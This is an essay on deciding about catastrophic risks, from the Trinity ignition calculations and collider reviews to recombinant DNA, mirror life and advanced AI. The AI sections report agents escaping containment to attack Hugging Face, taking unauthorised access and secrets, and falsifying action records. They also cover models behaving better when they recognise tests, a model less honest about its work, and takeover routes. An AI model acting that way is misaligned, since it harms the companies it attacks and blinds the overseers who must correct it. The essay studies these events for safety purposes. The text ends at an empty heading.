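Apollo's engineers could wreck a rocket engine, study the result and build a better one. That method doesn't work if the first failure might kill everyone, or release something that nobody can get back under control. Physicists considered the possibility of such a failure before the first atomic bomb test, and again before they switched on powerful particle colliders. Biologists considered it when they began to move genes between species. They now face it again with mirror life, a kind of organism that nobody has built yet.

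### The atomic bomb and the atmosphere

In 1942 physicists met at Berkeley, California, to work out whether they could build a bomb that released energy by splitting heavy nuclei. One of them, Edward Teller, was already thinking about a larger bomb that would use the heat of the first kind to fuse light nuclei, and he asked what that heat would do to the air. Two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can fuse and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough for more nitrogen to fuse, the reaction might spread around the planet. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who soon afterwards became head of the Los Alamos laboratory, was so alarmed that he went to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, one of the project's senior physicists.

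Hans Bethe, an expert on fusion in stars, checked Teller's idea. According to Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World*, he found that the calculation relied on unjustified assumptions and that a runaway reaction was extremely unlikely. In an interview in Horgan's *Oppenheimer, Bethe and the Doomsday Hypothesis* (2023), Bethe said that by the time of the Trinity test on 16 July 1945, he was completely certain a runaway reaction would not happen. He worried instead that the bomb might not explode.

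Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller set out the argument in a report called LA-602. Burning can spread only if the hot air gains energy from fusion at least as fast as it loses energy. The main loss comes from electrons, which give off radiation when they pass close to nuclei. Cold air is so transparent to this radiation that most of it escapes without heating the next layer. The three physicists compared the rates of gain and loss at each temperature. If the loss is always larger, the burning dies out however it starts.

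Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse at such energies, so the physicists deliberately overestimated the danger. Their most cautious calculation assumed that any two nuclei that touched would fuse, and that all the energy released would stay in the air. Energy losses still exceeded gains at every temperature, but the ratio of losses to gains fell as the air got hotter. The historian Alex Wellerstein, in a comment that Horgan reproduces, puts the lowest ratio at about 1.6 and adds that the physicists found this uncomfortably low.

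A ratio of 1.6 means that, to keep up with the losses, fusion would have to release energy 60% faster than they had assumed. This margin is wider than it looks, because the rate they had assumed was close to the highest they thought possible rather than their best guess. The air would also have to reach tens of billions of degrees, thousands of times the temperature at the centre of the Sun. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* quotes their conclusion that only bombs much larger than any then planned could reach the required temperature. Even then, the escaping radiation would take extra energy from the electrons through the Compton effect.

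LA-602 left open a distant possibility that the air might burn in some less simple way, and described more work as highly desirable because the argument was complex and had little experimental support. The report dates from August 1946, more than a year after the Trinity test, so it may not match exactly what the physicists had worked out beforehand. In 1951, before the first test of a hydrogen bomb, Teller asked another group to redo the calculation, and they reached essentially the same conclusion. In the 1970s, scientists at the Livermore laboratory found that the oceans could burn only if they held 20 times as much deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, and someone set off a bomb far larger than anyone could build.

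### Compton's disputed limit

In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck wrote that Compton had told her in an interview he would have stopped the project if the chance of vaporising the Earth was more than about three in a million. Calculations had supposedly put the chance slightly lower. Bethe rejected the story and thought Buck had misunderstood Compton. Inside Science reports that he wrote in 1976, "Ignition is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible." In Nautilus, Philip Ball doubts how much of the interview took place, because many of its quotations repeat Compton's 1956 memoir almost word for word.

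Wellerstein suspects that Bethe had grown tired of the question and later played down how much concern there was in 1945. That may be right, but it does not support Buck's figure. The argument in LA-602 produces a ratio of energy losses to gains, and nobody can turn that ratio into a probability of disaster without also judging how likely the physicists were to be wrong. If Compton did use a limit of three in a million, it must have expressed his confidence in the calculation.

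Such a limit would also have been less strict than it sounds. About 2.3 billion people were alive in 1945, so a risk of three in a million amounts to about 7,000 expected deaths. Almost none of those people knew about the bomb or the calculation. The main reason for hurrying had been Germany's own bomb project, and Germany had surrendered two months before the test.

The physicist Max Tegmark, who campaigns for AI safety, has nevertheless taken Compton as a model. In May 2025 he proposed that AI companies calculate a "Compton constant", which he defined, according to PC Gamer, as "the probability that we will lose control" over a superintelligence. He hoped that if several companies agreed on a calculation, the result would create political pressure for safety rules. The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that his own calculation gave a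 90% probability that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's existence. A company that published such a figure would have to reveal its assumptions, which would be useful even if no theory of AI can yet support the number as well as physics supported Bethe's.

### Particle colliders and cosmic rays

The Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider, or RHIC, smashes gold nuclei together at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. In 1999, a year before its first collisions, the physicist Frank Wilczek replied to a magazine reader's worry about black holes and mentioned that the collider might instead make strangelets. These are small lumps of matter containing strange quarks as well as the up and down quarks of ordinary nuclei. A strangelet of the wrong kind might convert every nucleus it touched into more strange matter, until it had converted the whole Earth. Wilczek called this "not plausible",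 but *The Sunday Times* soon ran the headline "Big Bang machine could destroy Earth".

For strangelets to cause a disaster, several unlikely things would all have to be true. *Agencies and Science-Experiment Risk* (2016) explains that strangelets would have to exist and form fairly stable lumps, and the collider would have to be able to make them. They would also need a negative charge, because nuclei are positive and would repel a positive strangelet, but theory strongly favoured a positive charge. Earlier experiments at Brookhaven and at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, had looked for strangelets and found none, according to *Accelerator Disaster Scenarios, the Unabomber, and Scientific Risks* (2008).

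Brookhaven's director, John Marburger, asked four physicists to review the danger: Wilczek, Robert Jaffe and Wit Busza of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and Jack Sandweiss of Yale. Their *Review of Speculative "Disaster Scenarios" at RHIC* combined the theory with evidence from nature. Cosmic rays, fast particles from space, include heavy nuclei such as iron and have been hitting the Moon for billions of years. *The Black Hole Case* (2009) explains that if such collisions could start the disaster, they would have done so long ago.

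The comparison is not exact, because anything a cosmic ray makes when it hits the Moon is moving fast, and a fragile strangelet might break up before it could do harm. Two beams that meet head-on in a collider can leave a strangelet almost at rest. In *Problems with empirical bounds for strangelet production at RHIC* (2000), the Cambridge physicist Adrian Kent looked for ways the cosmic-ray evidence could fail, and found that it might not rule out strangelets with particularly unfortunate properties. He did not think this weakened the separate theoretical case against dangerous strangelets.

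His other criticism concerned what counts as a small risk. Another group of physicists had used cosmic rays to put the chance of disaster at no more than about two in 100 million. With six billion people alive at the time, that limit still allowed up to 120 expected deaths. The real risk could have been zero, but the cosmic-ray evidence alone could not show that. Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, compared this limit with the rules for exposing people to radiation. By the same standard, even if future generations counted for nothing, the risk would have to be no more than about 10⁻¹⁵ a year (one in a million billion), or about six millionths of an expected death a year.

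Kent wanted people to agree on an acceptable risk before an experiment, and to involve experts with no stake in it. Marburger's panel fell short on the second point, since Busza led one of the collider's experiments. The panel's arguments may have been correct, but outsiders had to trust people who wanted the collider to run.

CERN faced similar fears over its more powerful Large Hadron Collider (LHC), this time mainly about microscopic black holes. A black hole made by a cosmic ray might fly straight through the Earth, while a slow one made in the collider might stay and grow. In 2008 Steven Giddings and Michelangelo Mangano therefore studied white dwarfs and neutron stars, which are dense enough to stop even fast black holes. Many of these stars have survived for a very long time, so CERN's safety group concluded that the collider was safe. An American court dismissed a suit to stop the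 LHC because the court lacked jurisdiction, and it did not decide whether the collider was dangerous.

### When the safety argument may be wrong

Physicists never published odds for a disaster at the LHC, but according to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), Mangano once spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰. Nobody can be that confident in a calculation, because people make mistakes far more often than that. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, give a formula for a safety argument that may itself be wrong. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound,

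P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Here P(X | A) is the chance of catastrophe if the argument is sound, and P(X | not A) is the chance if it is flawed. The argument supplies only the first figure.

Suppose an argument puts the risk at one in a billion but has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, and the risk is 1 in 1,000 if it is. The total is

(10⁻⁹ × 0.999) + (10⁻³ × 10⁻³) ≈ 10⁻⁶,

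or about one in a million, a thousand times the risk that the argument gave. Almost all of it comes from the chance of a mistake.

| Risk if the argument is sound | Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if it is flawed | Total risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 10⁻⁴⁰ | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a million | 1 in 1,000 | 2 in a billion |
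| 1 in a billion | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |

Lowering an argument's estimate of the risk therefore achieves almost nothing, but adding a second argument can help much more. If either of two arguments would be enough to show that the project is safe, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that both are flawed is 1 in a million. The RHIC panel's theory and its evidence from cosmic rays gave this kind of protection, to the extent that they did not share a mistake.

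Experts do make such mistakes. In March 1954 Los Alamos physicists expected a hydrogen bomb test called Castle Bravo to release the energy of about six million tons of TNT. It released about 15 million, because they had wrongly treated one form of lithium in the bomb as inert. The fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat. An error of that size, a factor of 2.5, would have exceeded the lowest margin in LA-602, so deliberately overestimating the danger in that report was more useful than making the calculation more precise.

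The hardest number to choose is the risk of disaster if the argument is flawed. A flawed argument can still have a true conclusion, and in most cases where the argument is flawed, nothing terrible would happen. Someone who thinks strangelets very unlikely on general grounds might put the risk at one in a billion, which would make the total reassuring, while someone with no idea might put it at one in ten. The formula doesn't show which estimate is right, but neither person can use it and still give 10⁻⁴⁰ as the chance of disaster.

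### Recombinant DNA and graded containment

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species, producing recombinant DNA. Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, planned to put DNA from a monkey virus that causes tumours in rodents into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Other scientists feared that the altered bacteria might escape and spread cancer. An escape would probably not have killed everyone, but bacteria multiply, and nobody could have recalled a strain once it had spread.

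Berg postponed the experiment. In July 1974 he and ten other scientists published a letter asking researchers everywhere to hold off on two kinds of work. One was giving bacteria genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance that they did not naturally carry. The other was inserting DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause tumours. The moratorium had no legal force, but researchers seem to have kept to it.

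In February 1975 about 140 scientists met at Asilomar, in California, and agreed that most recombinant DNA research could resume if the precautions matched the estimated danger. Low-risk experiments needed only ordinary good practice, while riskier ones needed sealed laboratories and bacteria too weak to survive outside them. The scientists postponed the most dangerous experiments, such as copying DNA from highly dangerous microbes, because no existing containment seemed good enough.

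The National Institutes of Health, which funds most American medical research, turned this into detailed guidelines in 1976. For some experiments, it required bacterial strains in which no more than one cell in 100 million could preserve the inserted DNA outside the laboratory. The microbiologist Roy Curtiss bred a strain that would die when exposed to bile and could not build its cell wall without a chemical missing from the human gut.

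This standard was strict but not sufficient. Ten millilitres of dense culture can hold ten billion bacteria, so about 100 might survive if someone spilled it all. If the laboratory's other barriers let out only one cell in 10,000, the expected number of survivors outside would fall to 0.01. The benefit of combining barriers, like that of combining two safety arguments, depends on their failing independently.

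Containment also let scientists test the dangers they feared. Researchers at the National Institutes of Health engineered *E. coli* to carry DNA from a virus that causes tumours in mice, then gave mice the bacteria by mouth or injection. The bacteria were far less infectious than the virus. Other studies found that the laboratory strain of *E. coli* survived poorly in the human gut. The agency began to relax its guidelines in 1978, and by the early 1980s most experiments needed no special containment.

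Nobody in 1974 had the evidence that now makes the moratorium look unnecessary, and the pause delayed most of the work by only about seven months. A more serious criticism is that the people who wrote the rules wanted to do the research. They also kept biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. People who lived near the laboratories had little say until 1976, when the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, held hearings and asked Harvard and MIT to suspend the riskier experiments for several months.

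### Mirror life

Many molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, like a pair of gloves. Natural proteins consist almost entirely of left-handed amino acids, while DNA contains right-handed sugars. A mirror bacterium would be made with the opposite forms. In December 2024, a group of 38 scientists warned against creating one (Axios, *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"*, 2024). Two of them later wrote in Think Global Health that someone could build one within 10 to 30 years, and that some of the group had spent years working towards the technology.

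They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognise a mirror bacterium, because immune systems identify invaders partly by the shape of their molecules. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* explains that the viruses and predators that keep natural bacteria in check might not affect it either, and that most antibiotics would probably do little. A mirror bacterium would find fewer nutrients it could use, but if it could feed itself well enough, it might spread through the environment and infect many species at once.

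The group advised scientists not to create mirror bacteria unless compelling evidence emerged that the bacteria would be safe. According to Chemistry World, the group judged the likely benefits limited because there are other ways to make the useful molecules. It still supported research on how the immune system responds to individual mirror molecules, which cannot reproduce. Chemists can already make many of these molecules, and doctors treat dialysis patients with a drug built almost entirely from right-handed amino acids.

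The danger is a prediction, and some specialists think the group overstated it. The American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025) reported one scientist's complaint that the group had not discussed in enough depth how the immune system might respond and how many drugs might help. Experiments on mirror molecules could settle some of these questions, but learning how a whole mirror bacterium would behave in a forest or a human body would require making one.

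A laboratory could try to contain a mirror bacterium as Curtiss contained *E. coli*, for example by making it depend on an artificial nutrient. This might prevent an accident with that strain, but it would not stop someone who had learned the method from building a hardier one. Even a safe first experiment could therefore make a later disaster easier to cause.

Several institutions have since acted on the warning. Participants at a 2025 conference held in the spirit of Asilomar signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly shows it would not pose severe risks. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a worldwide moratorium, but a biosecurity expert quoted in The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* was disappointed that major scientific bodies had not immediately imposed one. Researchers discussed the risks at a workshop recorded in the National Academies'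 *Mirror Image Biology* (2026). In March 2026 the United Nations' scientific advisory board warned that further progress could increase "the range of actors who might attempt to assemble a replicating mirror organism", as quoted by BBC Science Focus.

In July 2026 the United States banned federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Scientists met in Singapore in late September to work on recommendations for governments. But The Straits Times reports that no global ban exists and that many restrictions do not cover privately funded work. Scientists disagree about where to stop, because the techniques that produce useful mirror molecules are also steps towards a mirror bacterium. The article suggests watching research more closely as it gets nearer to an organism that can reproduce.

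### When theory, containment or abstaining was enough

Physicists could use theory to estimate an upper limit on the danger from Trinity and the colliders because the feared disasters had to follow a few well-understood physical laws. For Trinity, they only had to show that one necessary step, a net gain of energy in the hot air, would not happen. The physicists could also assume the worst wherever they were unsure and still reach a reassuring answer. Biologists could not set such a limit for an altered bacterium because it might interact with other living things in too many ways to list.

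Containment worked for recombinant DNA because some experiments were less dangerous than others. Scientists could begin with weak bacteria and harmless genes, then use what they learned to assess riskier experiments. They could also repeat a failed test. With mirror life, the experiment that would answer the main question might create the danger. Not making mirror bacteria also gives up little, since people can have most of the benefits without them. Abstaining would be harder to justify if mirror bacteria were the only way to cure a common disease.

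In all four cases, scientists from the field judged the danger. The physicists, and the biologists at Asilomar, mostly concluded that they could go on with work they wanted to do. Several of the scientists who warned about mirror life advised against their own research, so they are harder to dismiss as self-interested, although they could still be wrong about the biology.

### What survival can and cannot show

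The atmosphere did not catch fire in 1945, and the colliders have run for years without harm, but this does not prove that the risk was tiny. Suppose that before Trinity, an observer on another planet thought a one-in-a-million risk and a 10% risk equally likely. After the test, the observer should still see about a 47% chance that the risk had been 10%, because people usually survive a 10% risk.

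The people on Earth may be justified in concluding even less, since they could never have observed any result but survival. Some philosophers therefore think their survival tells them nothing about the risk. Others disagree, arguing that a prisoner who is still alive after 50 marksmen have fired at him has good reason to suspect they meant to miss. Even if that is right, the same reasoning rules out only risks that would almost certainly have been fatal, so a survivor of Trinity could not use it to tell a 10% risk from none.

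The same difficulty affects the argument from cosmic rays. Even if cosmic rays often destroyed planets, every living physicist would be on a planet that had survived. In 2005 Tegmark and Bostrom got around this by considering when the Earth formed. If such disasters were frequent, most observers would live on planets that had formed early, before a disaster could reach them. Because the Earth formed fairly late, they concluded with 99.9% confidence that such natural disasters happen less than once in a billion years at any given place. White dwarfs and neutron stars provide more direct evidence, because astronomers would survive the destruction of a distant star and could see that it was gone.

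Survivors can also learn from events that would have looked different to them if the danger had been real. After 1945, weapons designers found it hard to start a large fusion reaction on purpose, even with carefully chosen fuel packed around an atomic bomb. That is better evidence that ordinary air would not burn than the fact that people survived the Trinity test, because no one would have been alive to observe the other outcome.

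## Which kind of case advanced AI is

People may also learn how dangerous advanced AI is from failures short of catastrophe. How much they can learn this way determines which earlier project AI resembles. If AI is like Apollo's main engine, developers can let systems fail, study the failures and build better systems. If it is like mirror life, nobody should run the most informative experiment.

The table compares AI with both groups of projects on five features. The last column assumes a superintelligence with a goal its developers did not intend. No such system exists, so the entries in that column rest on argument alone.

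| Feature | Apollo's engine, heart transplants | Trinity test, mirror life | AI systems of 2026 | A misaligned superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small-scale tests predict full scale | Mostly | No | Partly | Unknown |
| Failures show themselves | Yes | Perhaps only in the disaster | Yes, sometimes late | Perhaps not |
| People can undo the damage | Enough to try again | No | Mostly, so far | No, if it takes control |
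| People can stop the work | Yes | Only beforehand | Yes, for weeks at a time | Only while they can switch it off |
| Those exposed have agreed | Partly | No | Some users, no bystanders | No |

### The first critical try

Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, is the best-known defender of the view that people may be unable to recover from a single failure of advanced AI. He argued in 2022 that people can learn a lot from AI systems too weak to kill them, but will at some point run one strong enough to do so, and that a bad enough mistake on this first critical try would leave nobody to correct it. He thought people would work out how to align such a system within about a hundred years if they had unlimited retries.

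Critics often reply that developers will experiment on weaker systems first. In 2026 Yudkowsky answered that he had never denied this, and that the question is whether developers can learn enough from the experiments. Someone who wants to know whether to trust a man with a billion dollars learns little by lending him ten dollars, because a patient thief would repay the loan. Similarly, experiments on a weak AI system are safe because it cannot take over, but for the same reason they reveal little about what it would do if it could.

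He gives the example of Viking 1, an American spacecraft that landed on Mars in 1976. Its engineers could not visit it, so they had designed it to accept new software by radio. In November 1982 they sent an update to protect its ageing battery. The update overwrote the program that pointed the antenna, and they never regained contact. They could correct many faults by radio, but not a fault that cut the radio link. People who supervise an AI system depend on a similar channel to correct it, and the system might have a reason to close that channel.

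Yudkowsky also expects many problems to appear late. Suppose deceiving developers is a problem of superintelligence with typical timing, so half of the others appear before it and half after. Developers would then meet the later half only once their systems could already deceive them. They could try to provoke those problems earlier in the laboratory, but only the ones they had foreseen.

Carlsmith (2024), in *On first critical tries in AI alignment*, accepts that there may be a first critical try but thinks people often read too much into it. Drinking from a bottle of water is a critical try in a sense, since the water might be poisoned, but the chance is tiny. People also sometimes succeed at something difficult the first time by practising where less is at stake, as they did before the Moon landing. The disagreement is therefore about whether developers can practise on systems similar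 enough to the dangerous one. Karnofsky, writing on Cold Takes, likewise rejects the inference from "we have not solved alignment" to "we are doomed".

Carlsmith distinguishes four situations in which AI could take over:

- A single AI system could do it alone.
- A group of systems could do it by coordinating.
- Many systems could do it without coordinating, if they all sought power within a short period.
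- Many systems could do it without coordinating over a longer period, if people failed to correct each case in time.

He thinks people might avoid the first situation altogether by never letting a system become strong enough, compared with the rest of the world, for it to arise. The second is harder to avoid, because people would probably need other AI systems to guard against the strongest one, and the guards might join it. Suppose each of ten AI guards has a 10% chance of joining an escape. The chance that all ten join is one in ten billion if they choose independently, but one in ten if they are copies that always choose alike.

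An AI system that tried to take over would also be doing it for the first time, which is a fair reason to doubt that it would succeed. But if it failed, people would still have to defeat every later attempt, unless they used the warning to change how they build AI.

John Wentworth, an independent alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that engineers can rely on building something, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it only if they notice the problem and survive it. He worried that training AI on human approval removes the problems people can see and leaves the ones they can't. He thought AI would probably turn out well if the usual method works, so safety researchers should concentrate on the cases where it fails. That is sensible advice about where to do research, but it does not show how likely those cases are.

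### The case for solving problems along the way

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton University, compare AI with electricity and the internet in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change the world over decades, because firms need a long time to turn new methods into products and reorganise their work around them. Adoption should be slowest where mistakes are dangerous, since people would trust a system with important tasks only after it had done well in minor ones.

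They also distinguish capability from power. A very capable system can do little harm without access to money, machines or networks, and people can restrict that access, audit it and install automatic cut-offs. On this view, safety depends more on the controls around a model than on its goals, and deception by an AI is an engineering problem that developers can work on like any other.

The attack on Hugging Face gives this view some support. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the models had been running without many of the safeguards that protect customers. When the company later tested them with ordinary controls, namely the instructions and surrounding software of its public ChatGPT service, their tendency to break into computer systems could fall more than a hundredfold. But the argument from slow adoption doesn't fit this case, because the attack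 came from inside a laboratory, mostly from a model that no customer had ever used, and the agents obtained access that nobody had decided to give them.

Yann LeCun, who shared a Turing Award for his work on neural networks, denies that an AI takeover is a serious danger. He argues that intelligence does not bring a wish to dominate, which evolved in people and some other animals for other reasons. He also doubts that today's language models lead to human-level intelligence, and expects engineers to work out the safety of better designs step by step, as they did with jet engines.

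However, the usual argument for danger is that even a system with no wish to dominate could be dangerous, because access and freedom from interference would help it do whatever it is trying to do. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were only trying to pass a test, and that was enough for them to break into another company's computers. LeCun could reply that they made no serious attempt to stay in control of anything. If he is right about language models, superintelligence will also come later, giving people longer to prepare.

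AI developers defend gradual progress by arguing that they can find and fix problems along the way. OpenAI's *Safety at every step* says that building safe AI "isn't one and done" and describes using real-world feedback to improve the company's models. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* argues that developers could catch and fix misalignment in early human-level systems even if they could not solve alignment. They would not need a complete theory to do this, just as the engineers who fixed Apollo's engine did not. *Putting up Bumpers* compares the safeguards to the bumpers that keep a child's bowling ball out of the gutter, but a misaligned AI system, unlike a bowling ball, might look for gaps in them.

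### How well small tests predict behaviour

An AI model can sometimes recognise that it is being tested, so its test results are harder to rely on than those the engineers got by setting off bombs inside the Apollo programme's engine. In September 2025 OpenAI and Apollo Research, a company that tests AI for deception, reported an attempt to train models not to take covert actions, such as lying or withholding information. In OpenAI's o3 model, covert actions fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. But the trained models also remarked more often that they were being tested, and further experiments showed that believing this made them behave better.

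Some of the improvement may therefore disappear outside the laboratory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the trained model recognises nine tests in ten and always behaves well when it does. A measured rate of 0.4% then means it acts covertly in 4% of the cases it does not recognise as tests. If the original model recognised no tests, training has made covert action about three times rarer, rather than 30 times.

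Tests can also make a model look worse than it would be in use, as the July evaluations did by leaving out the customer safeguards. Imperfect tests can still be useful. OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but its researchers found that it did worse than its predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, on measures of alignment. OpenAI's head of safety systems, Saachi Jain, said the new model was less honest about what it had done and continued tasks without asking permission, according to a Wall Street Journal account reproduced in the blog post *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

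The researchers could see these faults because they appeared during tests. A model that behaved badly only when it predicted that it would succeed would be much harder to catch. The setback also shows that a newer model can be less aligned than an older one, so developers can't assume that good results for one version will hold for the next.

Small tests of today's systems predict behaviour well enough to find many faults but not well enough to rule out the worst ones. No test of a superintelligence exists yet, and models' ability to recognise when they are being tested is a reason to expect predictions to get less reliable as models become more capable.

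### Detecting the attack on Hugging Face

The attack was much larger than it first appeared. Axios reported in *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) that METR and Redwood Research, both independent organisations, sent investigators to OpenAI's offices for six days. One investigator, Ajeya Cotra of METR, had expected to find a few agents that had escaped separately. *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (Cotra, 2026) instead describes about 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 worked together on the attack.

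OpenAI was slow to understand what was happening. One of its teams noticed in late May that an agent was using an unauthorised message board and that some agents had reached the internet. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, but the on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop. In early July OpenAI repaired a service that the agents had overloaded, then resumed its evaluations. The leaders who handled the repair did not know how important the message board was.

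OpenAI's agents began to break into Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. Hugging Face caught and contained the attack and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI's own alarm came on 19 July, eight days after the attack began and three days after Hugging Face's announcement. OpenAI connected its agents to the attack the next day and told the public on 21 July.

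The detection was late partly because of an ordinary lapse. OpenAI had automated monitors that read a model's written reasoning, but it did not run them on these evaluations. It later estimated that its improved monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. NASA had made a similar mistake when it tested Apollo's engine thoroughly but not the cabin.

OpenAI had improved the monitors by studying this attack, so replaying it is an easy test for them. A separate incident in September is better evidence. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that when a research model reached the internet during training, the monitors flagged it within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later.

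Such monitoring works best if a model writes down what it intends to do. Many of the agents in July did, and some noted that the attack was probably unauthorised before continuing. OpenAI defines monitorability as how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from a model's reasoning and actions. GPT-6 Astra was a step backwards because its reasoning is less monitorable.

Suppose a monitor catches 95% of the violations that a model mentions in its reasoning and 40% of those it doesn't. If the model mentions 90% of its violations, the monitor misses about 10% of all violations. If the model mentions only 60%, the monitor misses 27%. Developers could therefore lose much of their ability to detect failures even if no model behaved worse.

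Some of the July agents also tried to falsify the records of their actions. Cotra thinks they were trying to fool an automated scorer rather than the people investigating them, but similar tricks could work on people. She doubts that the next warning will be as clear, because future agents may hide their actions better and companies may conceal what they find.

Present AI systems often fail visibly. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR had documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, escaped from tests or faked results. Nobody knows how many incidents went unnoticed. By October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It discovered most of this activity only because it searched its old records after July.

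### Repairing the damage

People could repair most of the damage from the July attack. The agents ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private code repositories, but the company kept operating. OpenAI found no effect on its customers' data. Engineers can rebuild a server and change a stolen password. But GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the models involved, had copied some private test data into a public dataset, and engineers can't be sure of recovering private information once it is public.

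The agents' access to OpenAI's own systems is more worrying. They gained administrator control of a research cluster and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for the company's security monitoring. The monitoring still worked well enough to raise the alarm on 19 July. But agents that wanted to stay undetected might have attacked it first, leaving people with the problem that ended the Viking mission.

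Cotra thinks a future attack could become irreversible. Agents might set up a hidden, lasting operation inside an AI company and weaken the systems that would expose it. They could then recruit newer models while the company handed them more and more of its work. If governments and armed forces came to depend on the same models, the agents might be able to seize power. In August 2026 she thought agents would probably be able to start such an operation within six months, and felt the July attack was already more than halfway to a takeover.

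Her forecast deserves attention because she saw the evidence from inside OpenAI. However, "halfway" is hard to interpret, since the remaining steps may be much more difficult than those the agents have taken. In July they got in each other's way, attracted attention and kept attacking to get a better score that was out of reach. Some refused to take part, and a few tried to stop others from taking private data. Readers of her article also pointed out that most ways of defeating humanity by force would probably not be available to AI within six months.

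A superintelligence might be able to prevent people from switching it off, so there is less doubt that it could do irreversible damage than that it would try to.

### Whether developers can stop

OpenAI stopped parts of its work several times in 2026. After the July attack, it paused reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, for two weeks on the models it planned to release. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) reported in August that the company's largest planned run was still on hold and that the new security measures had caused significant costs and delays. Monitoring alone added about 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covered.

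After the September incident, OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again. It had teams of AI agents attack its defences, and they found ways to escape, move between systems and reach the internet. OpenAI fixed these weaknesses and resumed training on 1 October, 11 days after the pause began, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

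The two training pauses lasted about 25 days in total, far less than NASA's halts after the Apollo fire and the Challenger accident. OpenAI had rivals to consider, and software is quicker to repair than a spacecraft, but OpenAI also decided for itself when it was safe to continue. It reported finding no easy way in its tests for agents to get online without its monitors detecting them, but there could still be a harder way.

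METR and Redwood Research announced on 22 October that an outside pilot review earlier in the year had also found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Agents could have used one of them to keep hundreds of their actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the reviewers it had fixed the weaknesses that affected the safeguards in use, but the reviewers had not checked this.

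The decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra shows that safety tests can stop a product as well as delay it. But OpenAI also had commercial reasons, because customers do not want an assistant that misleads them or exceeds its instructions. The company still hopes to train later models from the same base. Holding back a system that customers loved but that might be dangerous would be stronger evidence of a developer's restraint.

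A change in the emergency rules may matter more. In June the staff on call could let an evaluation continue because they saw no need to stop it. OpenAI now expects them to pause the activity that triggered any of the most serious alerts unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. The burden of proof now falls on staff who want to continue, whereas at NASA it fell on the engineers who wanted to postpone Challenger's launch.

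### Safety cases for training

OpenAI also wants a stronger reason for going ahead than the absence of an alarm. In guidelines for training frontier models, published on 29 September 2026, it proposed working towards a safety case before training continues. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. Regulators and engineers have long used such arguments in industries where failures can kill people.

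OpenAI would extend the idea from deployment to training. This makes sense because the danger in July came from a model in a test environment. OpenAI's guidelines rely on three kinds of protection: training models to behave well, containing them, and monitoring what they do. For example, a developer would check whether its models recognise when they are being tested, and set a level of recognition at which work must stop. It would also keep records that agents cannot alter.

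The proposal is less strict than it may sound. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* reports that the company calls safety cases "an aspirational north star" and that the guidelines cover only reinforcement learning. OpenAI admitted that it would be hard to make a safety case for AI as rigorous as one for an aircraft or a nuclear power station, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

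By 18 November OpenAI had gone further. It had introduced safety cases and now required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and from internal use to release, according to *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also trains frontier models without live internet access. But the reviewers belong to OpenAI or to the board of its foundation, so outsiders still have to trust them.

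OpenAI also wrote in November that it "cannot yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm", and therefore depends heavily on containment during research. This is reasonable for a system that the containment can hold. The argument gets weaker as systems improve, because more capable systems are better at escaping and can be harder to monitor. A developer could not use the same safety case for a superintelligence, and would need evidence about what the system would do after containment failed.

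### People who never agreed

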